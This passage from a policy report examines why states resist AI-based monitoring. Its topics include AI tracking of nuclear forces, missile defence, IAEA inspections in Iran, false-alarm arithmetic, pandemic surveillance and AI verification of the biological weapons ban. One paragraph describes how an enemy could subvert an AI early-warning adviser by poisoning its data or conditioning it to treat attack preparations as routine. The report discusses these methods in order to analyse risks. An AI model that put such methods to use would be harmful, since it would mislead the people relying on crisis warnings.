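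Using deception to restore the deterrent would make war harder to prevent, however, and could make the warning system useless. A country that hides its launchers from an attacker's satellites also hides them from a centre trying to work out whether the country is preparing an attack. The centre might also mistake decoys leaving a garrison for real launchers and raise a false alarm.

Recent research on submarines is mostly reassuring. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, really improves detection, and that the improvement is small. He concluded that none of these technologies seriously threatens today's safe submarine forces in the near term. Stefanick (2025) goes further, concluding that the geography and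 physics of the oceans make new undersea technology more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them for long. In 2020, the Australian National University School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the advantages of missile submarines were "likely to evaporate". However, it was looking about 30 years ahead, so it doesn't directly contradict Sanchez.

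Some of the more dramatic claims about AI and submarine hunting deserve caution. In 2025, the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese study which said that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. The system relies partly on sonar buoys dropped by helicopters. Helicopters can search only a small part of an ocean, so the figure probably applies more to catching a submarine in an area already being searched than to finding one on patrol. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raised the possibility that the announcement was psychological warfare.

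Geography could still make some submarines easier to find than others. Horowitz told a US congressional commission that China could build extensive underwater sensors inside the First Island Chain, the islands running from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, where a rival might wait for them. Even there, Horowitz thinks a rival would need better batteries and smaller electronics, as well as better AI, to deploy the many sensors required.

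There is less public evidence about mobile missiles. Horowitz doubts that a strike on them would succeed, because an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country while their crews tried to hide, and get each new position to a weapon before the launcher moved again. He accepts that there isn't enough evidence to settle the question, because armed forces have barely begun to use AI in this area.

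Other writers expect much more from future AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine that AI far more capable than people could create a "transparent ocean", locate every mobile launcher, or enable a missile defence that stops all retaliation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Defenders might struggle to keep up because they replace their forces slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. However, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that nuclear arsenals might resist interference by advanced AI, partly because their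 technology is simple.

The evidence so far suggests that a country with quiet submarines has little reason to fear AI tracking in the next few years. A country with a small force of truck-mounted missiles, or with submarines that an enemy can lie in wait for, has more reason to fear it and is likely to refuse monitoring that its better-protected rivals could accept. Lieber and Press expect similar resistance to further nuclear cuts from countries that lag behind in finding and striking weapons, because a smaller arsenal leaves an attacker with fewer targets.

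### What a threatened state might do

Russia shows how a country might respond when it loses confidence in its hidden missiles. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow planned around 2000 to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later reinvested in silos with a heavy missile called Sarmat, apparently because its leaders had begun to doubt that the mobile force would survive. An attacker could destroy the silos too, so Russia would have to fire the missiles before an incoming attack arrived, which leaves very little time to discover that a warning is false.

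Russia also developed Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. Geist and Lohn think it was meant to guarantee retaliation despite American missile defences and counterforce weapons. They also report that Russian and Chinese planners are seriously alarmed that AI could track their mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn are American analysts who were writing in 2018, and neither government has said it would reject AI-based prevention for this reason.

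A state could also respond by automating retaliation. The Soviet Union considered a system nicknamed "Dead Hand", which would have launched missiles by itself if it lost contact with the leadership. It seems to have chosen a version called Perimetr that passed launch authority to officers instead. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that automatic launch can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces the leader's control. Horowitz expects countries to take such risks with AI mainly when they doubt that their weapons would survive. If he is right, a monitoring system that made launchers easier to find could push a worried government towards automation and increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

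### Golden Dome

Missile defence is a contested form of prevention because it could save millions of lives from an accidental launch but also make it safer to strike first. AI could help by telling warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors to the warheads within minutes. The United States is trying to build a much larger missile defence system than it has today.

President Trump ordered a missile shield in January 2025, in an executive order titled "The Iron Dome for America", and later renamed the project Golden Dome. The order called missile and other aerial attack the most catastrophic threat facing the country. Until then, American defences had concentrated on small attacks, such as one from North Korea, and on accidental launches. The shield would cover attacks by any country and include interceptors in space. In May 2025, Trump said its success rate would be close to 100 per cent.

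In a joint statement on strategic stability that month, Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing" and said it rejected the link between offensive and defensive weapons. As the table above shows, each side's defences affect how many missiles the other needs. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, later accused the United States of pursuing absolute security for itself and urged it to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder, calling the shield a sovereign matter for the United States but saying that events would require new talks on strategic stability. These objections would apply whether or not AI guided the interceptors.

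In the American order, Washington had already argued that the threat had grown because rival powers were developing new ways to deliver weapons, and that they were building missile defences of their own. It also promised to guarantee America's second-strike capability. Russia and China could reply that Washington is protecting its own ability to retaliate while building a shield that might take away theirs.

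It's far from certain that the shield would work that well. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, examines how many space-based interceptors a defence would need. The main difficulty is that satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most interceptors are out of range when an enemy fires. If only one in 20 is close enough at any moment, an enemy that adds ten missiles to one field forces the United States to put 200 more interceptors into orbit just to aim one at each new missile. FPRI concludes that such a defence would be "expensive yet brittle", and easy for an enemy to get around.

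Russia and China have reason to worry about even a brittle missile shield, because it might stop the few missiles they had left after a first strike. They also have to plan decades ahead, when the shield might be much better. FPRI doubts that the interceptors would provide a good defence, but still expects them to encourage destabilising responses from America's rivals.

### Shared warnings and AI advice

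A country could also object to shared early warning or crisis advice even if the system revealed nothing about its launchers. A government with vulnerable missiles has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and it might fear that the system would stop it from retaliating when it needed to.

The simplest danger is that a shared system could wrongly report that no attack was under way, leading a country to wait and lose its missiles. Making the system more sensitive would reduce this risk but produce more false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Countries sharing a system would probably disagree about how sensitive to make it, because waiting for better evidence is riskier for a country with a few exposed launchers than for one with well-hidden submarines.

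AI could make early warning of a nuclear attack more or less reliable. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there is no data from real nuclear wars. Officers might also trust the software too much, so someone in Petrov's position might not question a false alarm. But software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and armed forces have strong reasons to test such systems thoroughly. A 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs argues that people must keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI from making things up and enemies from deceiving it.

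An enemy could try to create false reassurance deliberately. Geist and Lohn describe several ways to subvert an AI adviser. A hacker might change the system's input data or its advice. An enemy could also train the system to misread its behavior, for example by sending missile units into the field every spring for years, until the software treated the movement as routine, and then attacking in spring. Or it might look for a pattern of launches that a fully trained system would classify as safe even with missiles already in the air. That attack doesn't require access to the system, so good computer security alone wouldn't prevent it.

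Bad advice could also come from assumptions built into the software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions the Cuban missile crisis, in which an AI built on the assumption that everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. Leaders might follow such an adviser anyway. Geist and Lohn expected commanders to treat an AI's suggestions as at least equal to those of human advisers once AI beat people at war games. Some participants in the RAND workshops found that hard to believe, and opinion seemed to depend on age, with younger participants more comfortable with the idea.

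Governments have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024. These promises don't specify who should run a shared system. A president could make the final decision while relying on sensors that another country could switch off or software that another country had written. A nuclear power might find that loss of national control unacceptable even if no machine could launch a weapon. It could also keep its own warning system, but its leaders would then have to decide which to believe if the two disagreed.

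Geist and Lohn discuss the unusual idea of a country sharing its AI adviser with its enemy. If both sides could see what the software would advise, each would know which actions might lead to war, and miscalculation would become much less likely. But the enemy could also run the software thousands of times to find out how far it could go without provoking retaliation. Countries often deter each other partly by leaving that limit unclear, so a government may refuse to share its adviser even if it trusts the software completely.

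## Why do states see monitoring as surveillance or interference?

Governments also resist monitoring that would reveal nothing about their weapons. A country that shares its hospital records with an international warning system, for example, may worry about who will read them and what other countries will do if the software finds something alarming.

States may resist monitoring for at least five reasons. Intelligence services may get hold of the data. The state may come to depend on a foreign model or supplier. It may be unable to check the system's judgements. It may be falsely accused. Even a correct alarm may bring pressure from outside. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing about the others. For example, encryption can keep data away from spies, but it won't stop other countries closing their borders after an outbreak.

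### When inspections feed intelligence services

The best-known precedent is UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council set up in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it relied on governments for staff, equipment and information. Its technicians installed cameras to watch weapons sites between visits and send back pictures by radio. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in this network and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM.

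Iraq had let the cameras in and knew where they were, but it didn't know they had a second function. An AI monitoring system would raise the same difficulty, because a state could accept it without knowing everything it does. Chinese fears about tracking features in American AI chips are similar.

UNSCOM's inspectors left just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq never let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors. Iraq admitted UNMOVIC in 2002, but under threat of invasion, so it is unclear whether these reforms would have persuaded a government that was free to refuse inspections.

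### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as UN News' *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025) explains. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found that Iran was breaking its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in.

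Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Parliament accused the agency of giving Israel and the United States intelligence that had helped them attack nuclear sites and key personnel, according to Iran International. The law's conditions for resuming cooperation include respect for Iran's sovereignty and assurances about the security of its nuclear facilities and scientists. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that it was unclear who could give such assurances, since the IAEA has no power to prevent an attack. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, "vigorously" rejected the charge that the agency had aided the attackers, The National (2025) reported.

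Inspectors returned to some Iranian sites that autumn, but not to the bombed plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, Grossi said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026). The same week, Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

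Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September. That month the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA said in a report of 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, and proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. The agency had last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at the bombed sites. It estimates that this uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons.

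Two days later, the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over. He said the inspection request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added the condition that the IAEA first condemn the attacks.

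Gharibabadi's suspicion makes military sense even if every inspector is honest. Suppose an inspector reports that a centrifuge hall deep under a mountain has survived bombing. The IAEA reports to its member states, and the United States sits on its Board, so Washington would learn, without any spying, that it needed to bomb the hall again. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from a news agency linked to Iran, reports that Tehran itself argues that the United States can see what inspectors find and that nothing guarantees it won't use the information to choose targets. Iran also says that leaked files show Israel was monitoring the IAEA, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. If so, the agency may have been spied on without taking part in the spying.

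But Iran would also have reason to keep inspectors out if it were hiding the uranium. It has let them into Bushehr, which nobody suspects of holding the missing stock, and kept them away from the places where the stock might be. That pattern fits both explanations. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an American newspaper editorial, calls the latest demand a pretext and notes that Tehran has given several different reasons for refusing access. Eslami insists that the suspension is a wartime security measure and has nothing to do with secrecy, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the IAEA's inability to check is not itself evidence that Iran has moved the material towards a bomb. For example, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there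 the next day, but the bombing began that day.

Whatever Iran's motive was, RUSI warns that the strikes could convince other governments that openness gives no protection and may even help an adversary find targets or justify an attack. It adds that safeguards in Iraq prevented neither Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 nor the American invasion in 2003. Still, Israel said it attacked in 2025 because of its own intelligence, so the strikes are weak evidence that inspectors' data was decisive.

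### Foreign software and unexplained judgements

Even if no data leaks, a government may dislike having a foreign company's software help to judge it. The IAEA has faced this complaint for years because of Mosaic, a $50 million platform for its safeguards information. Palantir, an American data-analysis company built with CIA funding, supplied the analytical core. According to Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), the software helped the agency plan and justify 60 unscheduled inspections in Iran in about two years. The material it could process had grown thirtyfold in three years, to some 400 million "digital objects", including social media posts and satellite photographs.

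After the 2025 strikes, some writers blamed the IAEA's Mosaic software for the war. *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon* (Klarenberg, 2025) portrays it as a tool for "predictive espionage". Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) claims that Mosaic flagged an apparent surge in enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025, and that Israel reportedly based its intelligence on this assessment.

Grossi denies that software reached the agency's conclusions. "Our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines," he said, as quoted in Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025). *‘We must return to diplomacy’* (Le Masurier, Falk and Schaeffner, 2025) reports him saying that the agency does use AI to help process some data. Two facts support his denial. Inspectors had verified the uranium stock in person a few days before the war, so the agency didn't need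 software to know the stock was large. Governments on the Board made the finding against Iran by vote, based on a report that mostly repeated long-standing questions.

His answer doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Suppose software ranks 10,000 documents about a country's nuclear industry and an inspector reads the first 200. A person draws the conclusion, but the document that would have cleared the country may be number 5,000, and the country can't easily find this out. If it disputes a trace of uranium, a second laboratory can test the same dust, but to dispute a ranking it would need to see the software and the data. The agency has good reasons to withhold both. Some of the data comes from other governments' spies, and a country that was cheating could use the software to practise evading it.

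Physical evidence doesn't always settle an argument. When the IAEA reported undeclared nuclear activity at three sites in Iran, the Iranian government replied that someone had planted the suspicious traces and that the findings reflected "fabricated Israeli intelligence", according to Ynet's *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for ‘sabotage’*. A government determined to reject a finding will probably do so however transparent the method is, so transparency matters more for third countries deciding whom to believe.

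Some of those countries had raised concerns well before the war. Russia's envoy for non-proliferation, Vladimir Yermakov, said in 2018 that the IAEA's growing powers were justified only if safeguards stayed "objective, depoliticized, technically credible, clear to the member states". The Non-Aligned Group, which includes India and Brazil, said the agency's integrity and credibility were at stake. Bloomberg reported both remarks in an article about Palantir, but Yermakov was talking about the agency's powers in general, so his remark is only indirect evidence of how Russia views AI.

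A country that relies on a foreign AI model to spot outbreaks could lose access to it during a quarrel with the supplier's government, perhaps in the middle of an epidemic. The supplier could also change the model in an update, and the health ministry might not know why the warnings had changed. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 countries nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, capped sales to most others and effectively banned sales to about 25. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. Both times, access for governments that had counted on those chips depended on a decision made in Washington.

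Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, expects countries to find such dependence increasingly untenable as AI becomes more central to national power. He regrets this, because governments that build everything at home are likely to favour military uses and cooperate less. Most countries also lack the engineers, the electricity or enough text in their own languages to train good models, so insisting on a fully domestic system may leave them with no system at all.

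### A hundred false alarms

A secure system that a state builds itself can still flag innocent people. Suppose software screens 10,000 biological laboratories for secret weapons work, perhaps to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and ten of them are breaking the rules. The software detects 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other laboratories.

It will correctly flag about 9.5 violators on average. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 9,990 innocent laboratories, which is about 100. The share of alarms that are right is therefore:

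9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 0.09

So about 91 per cent of the accusations are false, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of the laboratories correctly. This happens because violations are rare, as in the earlier example of the banned launchers. The next table shows what would change the result.

| Conditions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
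| 10 violators, 1% false-alarm rate | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 violators, 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 violators, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10 violators, 1% false-alarm rate, then an equally good second check | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If both rely on the same purchasing records, both may wrongly flag a vaccine factory that buys unusual equipment.

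A government would look at the figures for its own country. If it has 400 laboratories, all innocent, and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, it should expect four false alarms each time the software runs, and it has about a 98 per cent chance of at least one. The software may also make more mistakes in countries that supplied little of its training data. If the rate were 3 per cent, the same government should expect 12 false accusations per run.

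Whether 9 per cent is a bad result depends on what an alarm leads to. An inspector who chose laboratories at random would visit about 1,000 to find one violator, but with the software's list she would visit 11 or 12. The list is therefore very useful for deciding where to ask questions first, but a very poor basis for sanctions. This is a problem for a cautious government, which has to agree to the system before it knows how its rivals will use the list.

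Someone could also cause false alarms on purpose. In 2018, Israel announced that its agents had stolen 55,000 files on Iran's past nuclear work, and several governments wanted the IAEA to examine them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group warned Bloomberg that even a small amount of false information could set off a series of needless snap inspections and wreck the nuclear deal. Andreas Persbo, who then ran a London organisation that advises governments on verification, thought an innocent mistake could do the same. He said "you'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real" if analysts put a false assumption into the system without marking it as doubtful.

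### Disease surveillance

A country that raises a correct public health alarm can suffer for it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and quickly told the world. Within days, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for being good at detecting new variants. Another government that saw this might delay reporting a variant it found.

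AI makes it harder for a government to delay reporting an outbreak, because software can detect signs of the outbreak first. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's EIOS platform picked up an online report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The WHO asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO may use unofficial sources such as news reports, but it must ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country refuses the WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. EIOS now includes AI, which could lead the WHO to send more requests for verification, and to send them sooner.

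A system that used hospital records or phone data would detect more than EIOS does, but it would also reveal much more about the population. Frazier observes that a state with large amounts of health or telecommunications data could build AI that recognises disease outbreaks or social movements before human analysts do. A map of where people are gathering can help trace an infection or find a protest. Governments may therefore fear foreign access to such data, and citizens may fear their own government's access to it.

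The data that states share can also end up with companies rather than spies. In early 2007, Indonesia, which had recorded many human deaths from H5N1 bird flu, was refusing to send virus samples to the WHO's laboratories. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it feared that Indonesians wouldn't be able to afford the vaccine. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that a country had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. She later also suggested that foreigners might use the samples to make biological weapons. She produced no proof of this, but access to vaccines was in fact unequal.

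The quarrel led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members adopted in 2011 after four years of talks. Countries share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them accept obligations in return. For example, a vaccine maker can promise the WHO at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine it produces. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to the coronavirus that spread in 2020.

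The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to cover other diseases. Its Article 22 addresses the fear of interference. Nothing in the agreement lets the WHO make a country impose lockdowns or vaccination mandates. Even *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a hostile article from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, acknowledges this.

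The clause had little chance of reassuring the United States, because President Trump had ordered American negotiators out of the talks that January. In July 2025, one day before the deadline for objections, his administration also rejected the amended International Health Regulations, citing the surveillance and sovereignty complaints described earlier. The amendments bind any country that does not object in time. The United States says it left the WHO on 22 January 2026. Canada, by contrast, accepted the amendments, which took effect there in May 2026.

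Countries can't yet sign the Pandemic Agreement because negotiators haven't finished its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. The annex would set up a system for quickly sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and for ensuring fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Formal talks resume in January.

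In the September round, governments still disagreed about which laboratories and sequence databases should take part and which microbes have pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, nevertheless reported a calm atmosphere. In November, Algeria, speaking for the African Group and several other countries, asked for discussion of a system in which states or regions would keep control of pathogen materials and data. Under this system, a manufacturer would need one contract with the country or a regional hub to access the data and another with the WHO to share the benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

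Control of genetic sequence data matters more now than it did in 2007. Scientists can often begin designing a vaccine from a sequence alone, as they did for COVID-19, so a country that keeps its samples but publishes its sequences gives up much of its bargaining power. Under the African proposal, anyone who wanted to train an outbreak-detection model on sequences from across the continent might need permission from several regional hubs, depending on how the contracts treated uses other than making medicines.

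The Trump administration and the African countries both appeal to sovereignty, but they want different things. The Trump administration wants no outside body to influence its health policy, and no share of vaccines would resolve that objection. The African countries are willing to share pathogens if they keep control of the data and receive a fair return, so their disagreement is mostly about terms. The designer of an AI warning system could do a lot to satisfy the African countries, but probably very little at present to satisfy the Trump administration.

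### What states already accept

Supporters of monitoring reply that states consent to much of it. More than 180 countries have agreements that let the IAEA check all their declared nuclear material. Most of them host its inspectors without public dispute, and have presumably decided that assurance about their neighbours is worth the intrusion. On this view, a state that signs a monitoring treaty is exercising its sovereignty, because nobody else could have made that decision for it.

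Critics can answer that old consent doesn't cover new software. Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974, decades before a program could link satellite photographs with social media posts. However, the agreements themselves require the IAEA to "take full account of technological developments". The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) cites this duty as a reason for exploring AI. The legal argument seems to favour the agency, at least for tools that analyse information it may already collect, but a government surprised by a new tool may still cooperate less.

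Supporters also argue that ignorance can damage sovereignty more than monitoring does. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, makes the general point that a pathogen threatening people anywhere can become a threat everywhere. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) reports that he cited a hantavirus outbreak from earlier in 2026 and an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

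The West African Ebola epidemic is a stronger example. The virus spread in Guinea for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014, and it killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Neighbouring countries closed their borders and airlines cancelled flights. Liberia's president had to ask the United States for help, and it sent nearly 3,000 troops. Earlier detection might have spared Liberia from needing foreign soldiers, whose presence is a much larger intrusion than a query from the WHO.

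This argument is persuasive about a country's interests over several years, but less persuasive about its government's short-term incentives. When a government reports an outbreak, its country immediately loses trade and tourism, while much of the benefit goes to other countries, and the outbreak might have died out by itself. Compensating countries that report early would change these incentives more than better software would.

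Supporters of nuclear monitoring say that openness protects a country from attack. Iran's experience complicates this claim, since inspectors were visiting its declared facilities when the bombing began. But RUSI notes that in the report Tehran condemns, the IAEA also said it had "no credible indication" of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme. Iran could quote that finding because inspectors had been there. Since Iran shut them out of the bombed sites, the agency has made no comparable statement in its favour.

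## How have states responded to AI verification of the biological weapons ban?

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. This is the closest a government has come to proposing AI-based prevention to the rest of the world. Few governments have answered him directly, and nearly all the disputes that have since slowed verification talks in Geneva predate his proposal.

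### Why the ban has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its 189 members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, note that the treaty contains no verification measures. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built a huge weapons programme, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

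Checking compliance is difficult because the ban depends on purpose. An inspector who finds a tank of bacteria has to work out what it is for. A member state may keep almost any microbe or fermentation tank for peaceful work, in types and amounts that suit that work, but none for a weapon. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that an advantage of the criterion is that it covers germs nobody has discovered yet.

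In 1995, parties to the biological weapons ban began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would add declarations and visits. By July 2001 they had a 218-page compromise text. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported it as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the text and any further effort to negotiate such an agreement, as Rissanen reported that day in *United States Rejects Protocol*.

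In a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued mainly that the protocol would not work. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of factories, which are easy to recognise because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. But almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Governments would declare only some of them, and inspectors would visit only some of those.

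Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 of them and receives 50 visits a year. If the declared sites are close to a random selection, as Mahley said they would be, a secret weapons laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of being on the list and, if listed, a 10 per cent chance of a visit that year. Its overall chance of a visit is therefore 0.5 per cent, and a government that wanted to cheat could lower that to zero by using a site it didn't have to declare.

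Mahley also wanted to protect secret work on defences against biological attack. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose. Declaring all biodefence work would put sensitive information at a risk he called "truly unbearable", while narrower declarations would leave places for a cheat to hide. This is the transparency-security trade-off, but Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate and complete information, so in his view the protocol would have failed even if the United States had no secrets to protect.

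Mahley also worried that inspections would expose trade secrets. A drug company's total capacity shows how large a market it expects, and the layout of its production line may show why it is more efficient than its rivals. The protocol let companies shield this information from inspectors, but Mahley said companies could never be sure what an inspector might infer from the rest. Shielding a lot might also look suspicious. A rival could then make a false accusation, and the company could refute it only by revealing the secrets it was trying to protect.

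Not all American experts agreed. According to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), testimony from the same hearing, former disarmament negotiator James Leonard told Congress that month that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still make the country safer. Other countries were also obstacles. In his Geneva speech, Mahley quoted delegations that wanted to delete every reference to commercial secrets from the protocol and to end separate export controls between its members. The talks might well have failed over those demands even if the United States had stayed.

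### The American proposal

Verification returned to the agenda slowly. In 2021, the Biden administration proposed a working group on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events reported. The treaty's members set up a Working Group at the end of 2022, with a mandate that included compliance and verification. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference later said its main achievement was breaking a "21-year-old deadlock", according to an automatic UN transcript. The Working Group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

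In a 58-minute speech on 23 September 2025, Trump blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic and promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system ...". He spent less than two minutes on the subject. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders observes that Trump was reading from a prepared text, so the rest of the administration had probably approved the idea. But the administration published no plan, and the public heard nothing more about the idea for over two months.

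Zanders also reports a rumour that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, pressed for the passage to be included late in the drafting. If so, he was promoting an international monitoring system two months after denouncing the WHO's health rules as global surveillance. The United States would lead the AI project but was leaving the WHO, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile.

On 15 December, American officials presented the idea to diplomats at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), invited them to discuss "What exactly is AI?" and how it could help combat biological weapons. The main speaker, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, help trace the attacker and screen orders for synthetic DNA. It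 could also help governments complete the yearly reports that members exchange to build confidence.

The last suggestion would address a gap in reporting. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a record 117 members had submitted that year's report by 9 December 2025, but 72 had not. Easier forms would probably bring in more reports from countries with few officials to write them. They would do much less to expose a government hiding weapons, since it could leave the weapons out of its report.

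DiNanno said only that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". He ended by calling for new thinking about verification but did not say what AI would contribute. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how to prepare AI for verification, how to make sure it worked and how to maintain confidence in it. The speakers sidestepped the questions, according to Zanders, who concluded that both the concept of verification and AI's role remained undefined.

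A government deciding whether to join would need to know much more, including what data the system used, who would build and run it, whether it would watch every member or only suspects, and what would happen after an alarm. Trump said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role, but his administration rejects global governance of AI, so it is unclear what that role could be.

### How other governments replied

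Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel (2025) in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. This second-hand praise is little evidence of whether Russia would let foreign software examine its laboratories. Russia has also been one of the more obstructive members in Geneva. The treaty's annual meeting was due to begin three days of work on the day of the American event, but Russian procedural objections ended it that afternoon. Such objections from Russia had also prevented substantive meetings in the two previous years.

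In a policy paper on arms control published on 27 November 2025, China restated its call for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. The sentence on verification that CBW Events quotes does not mention AI.

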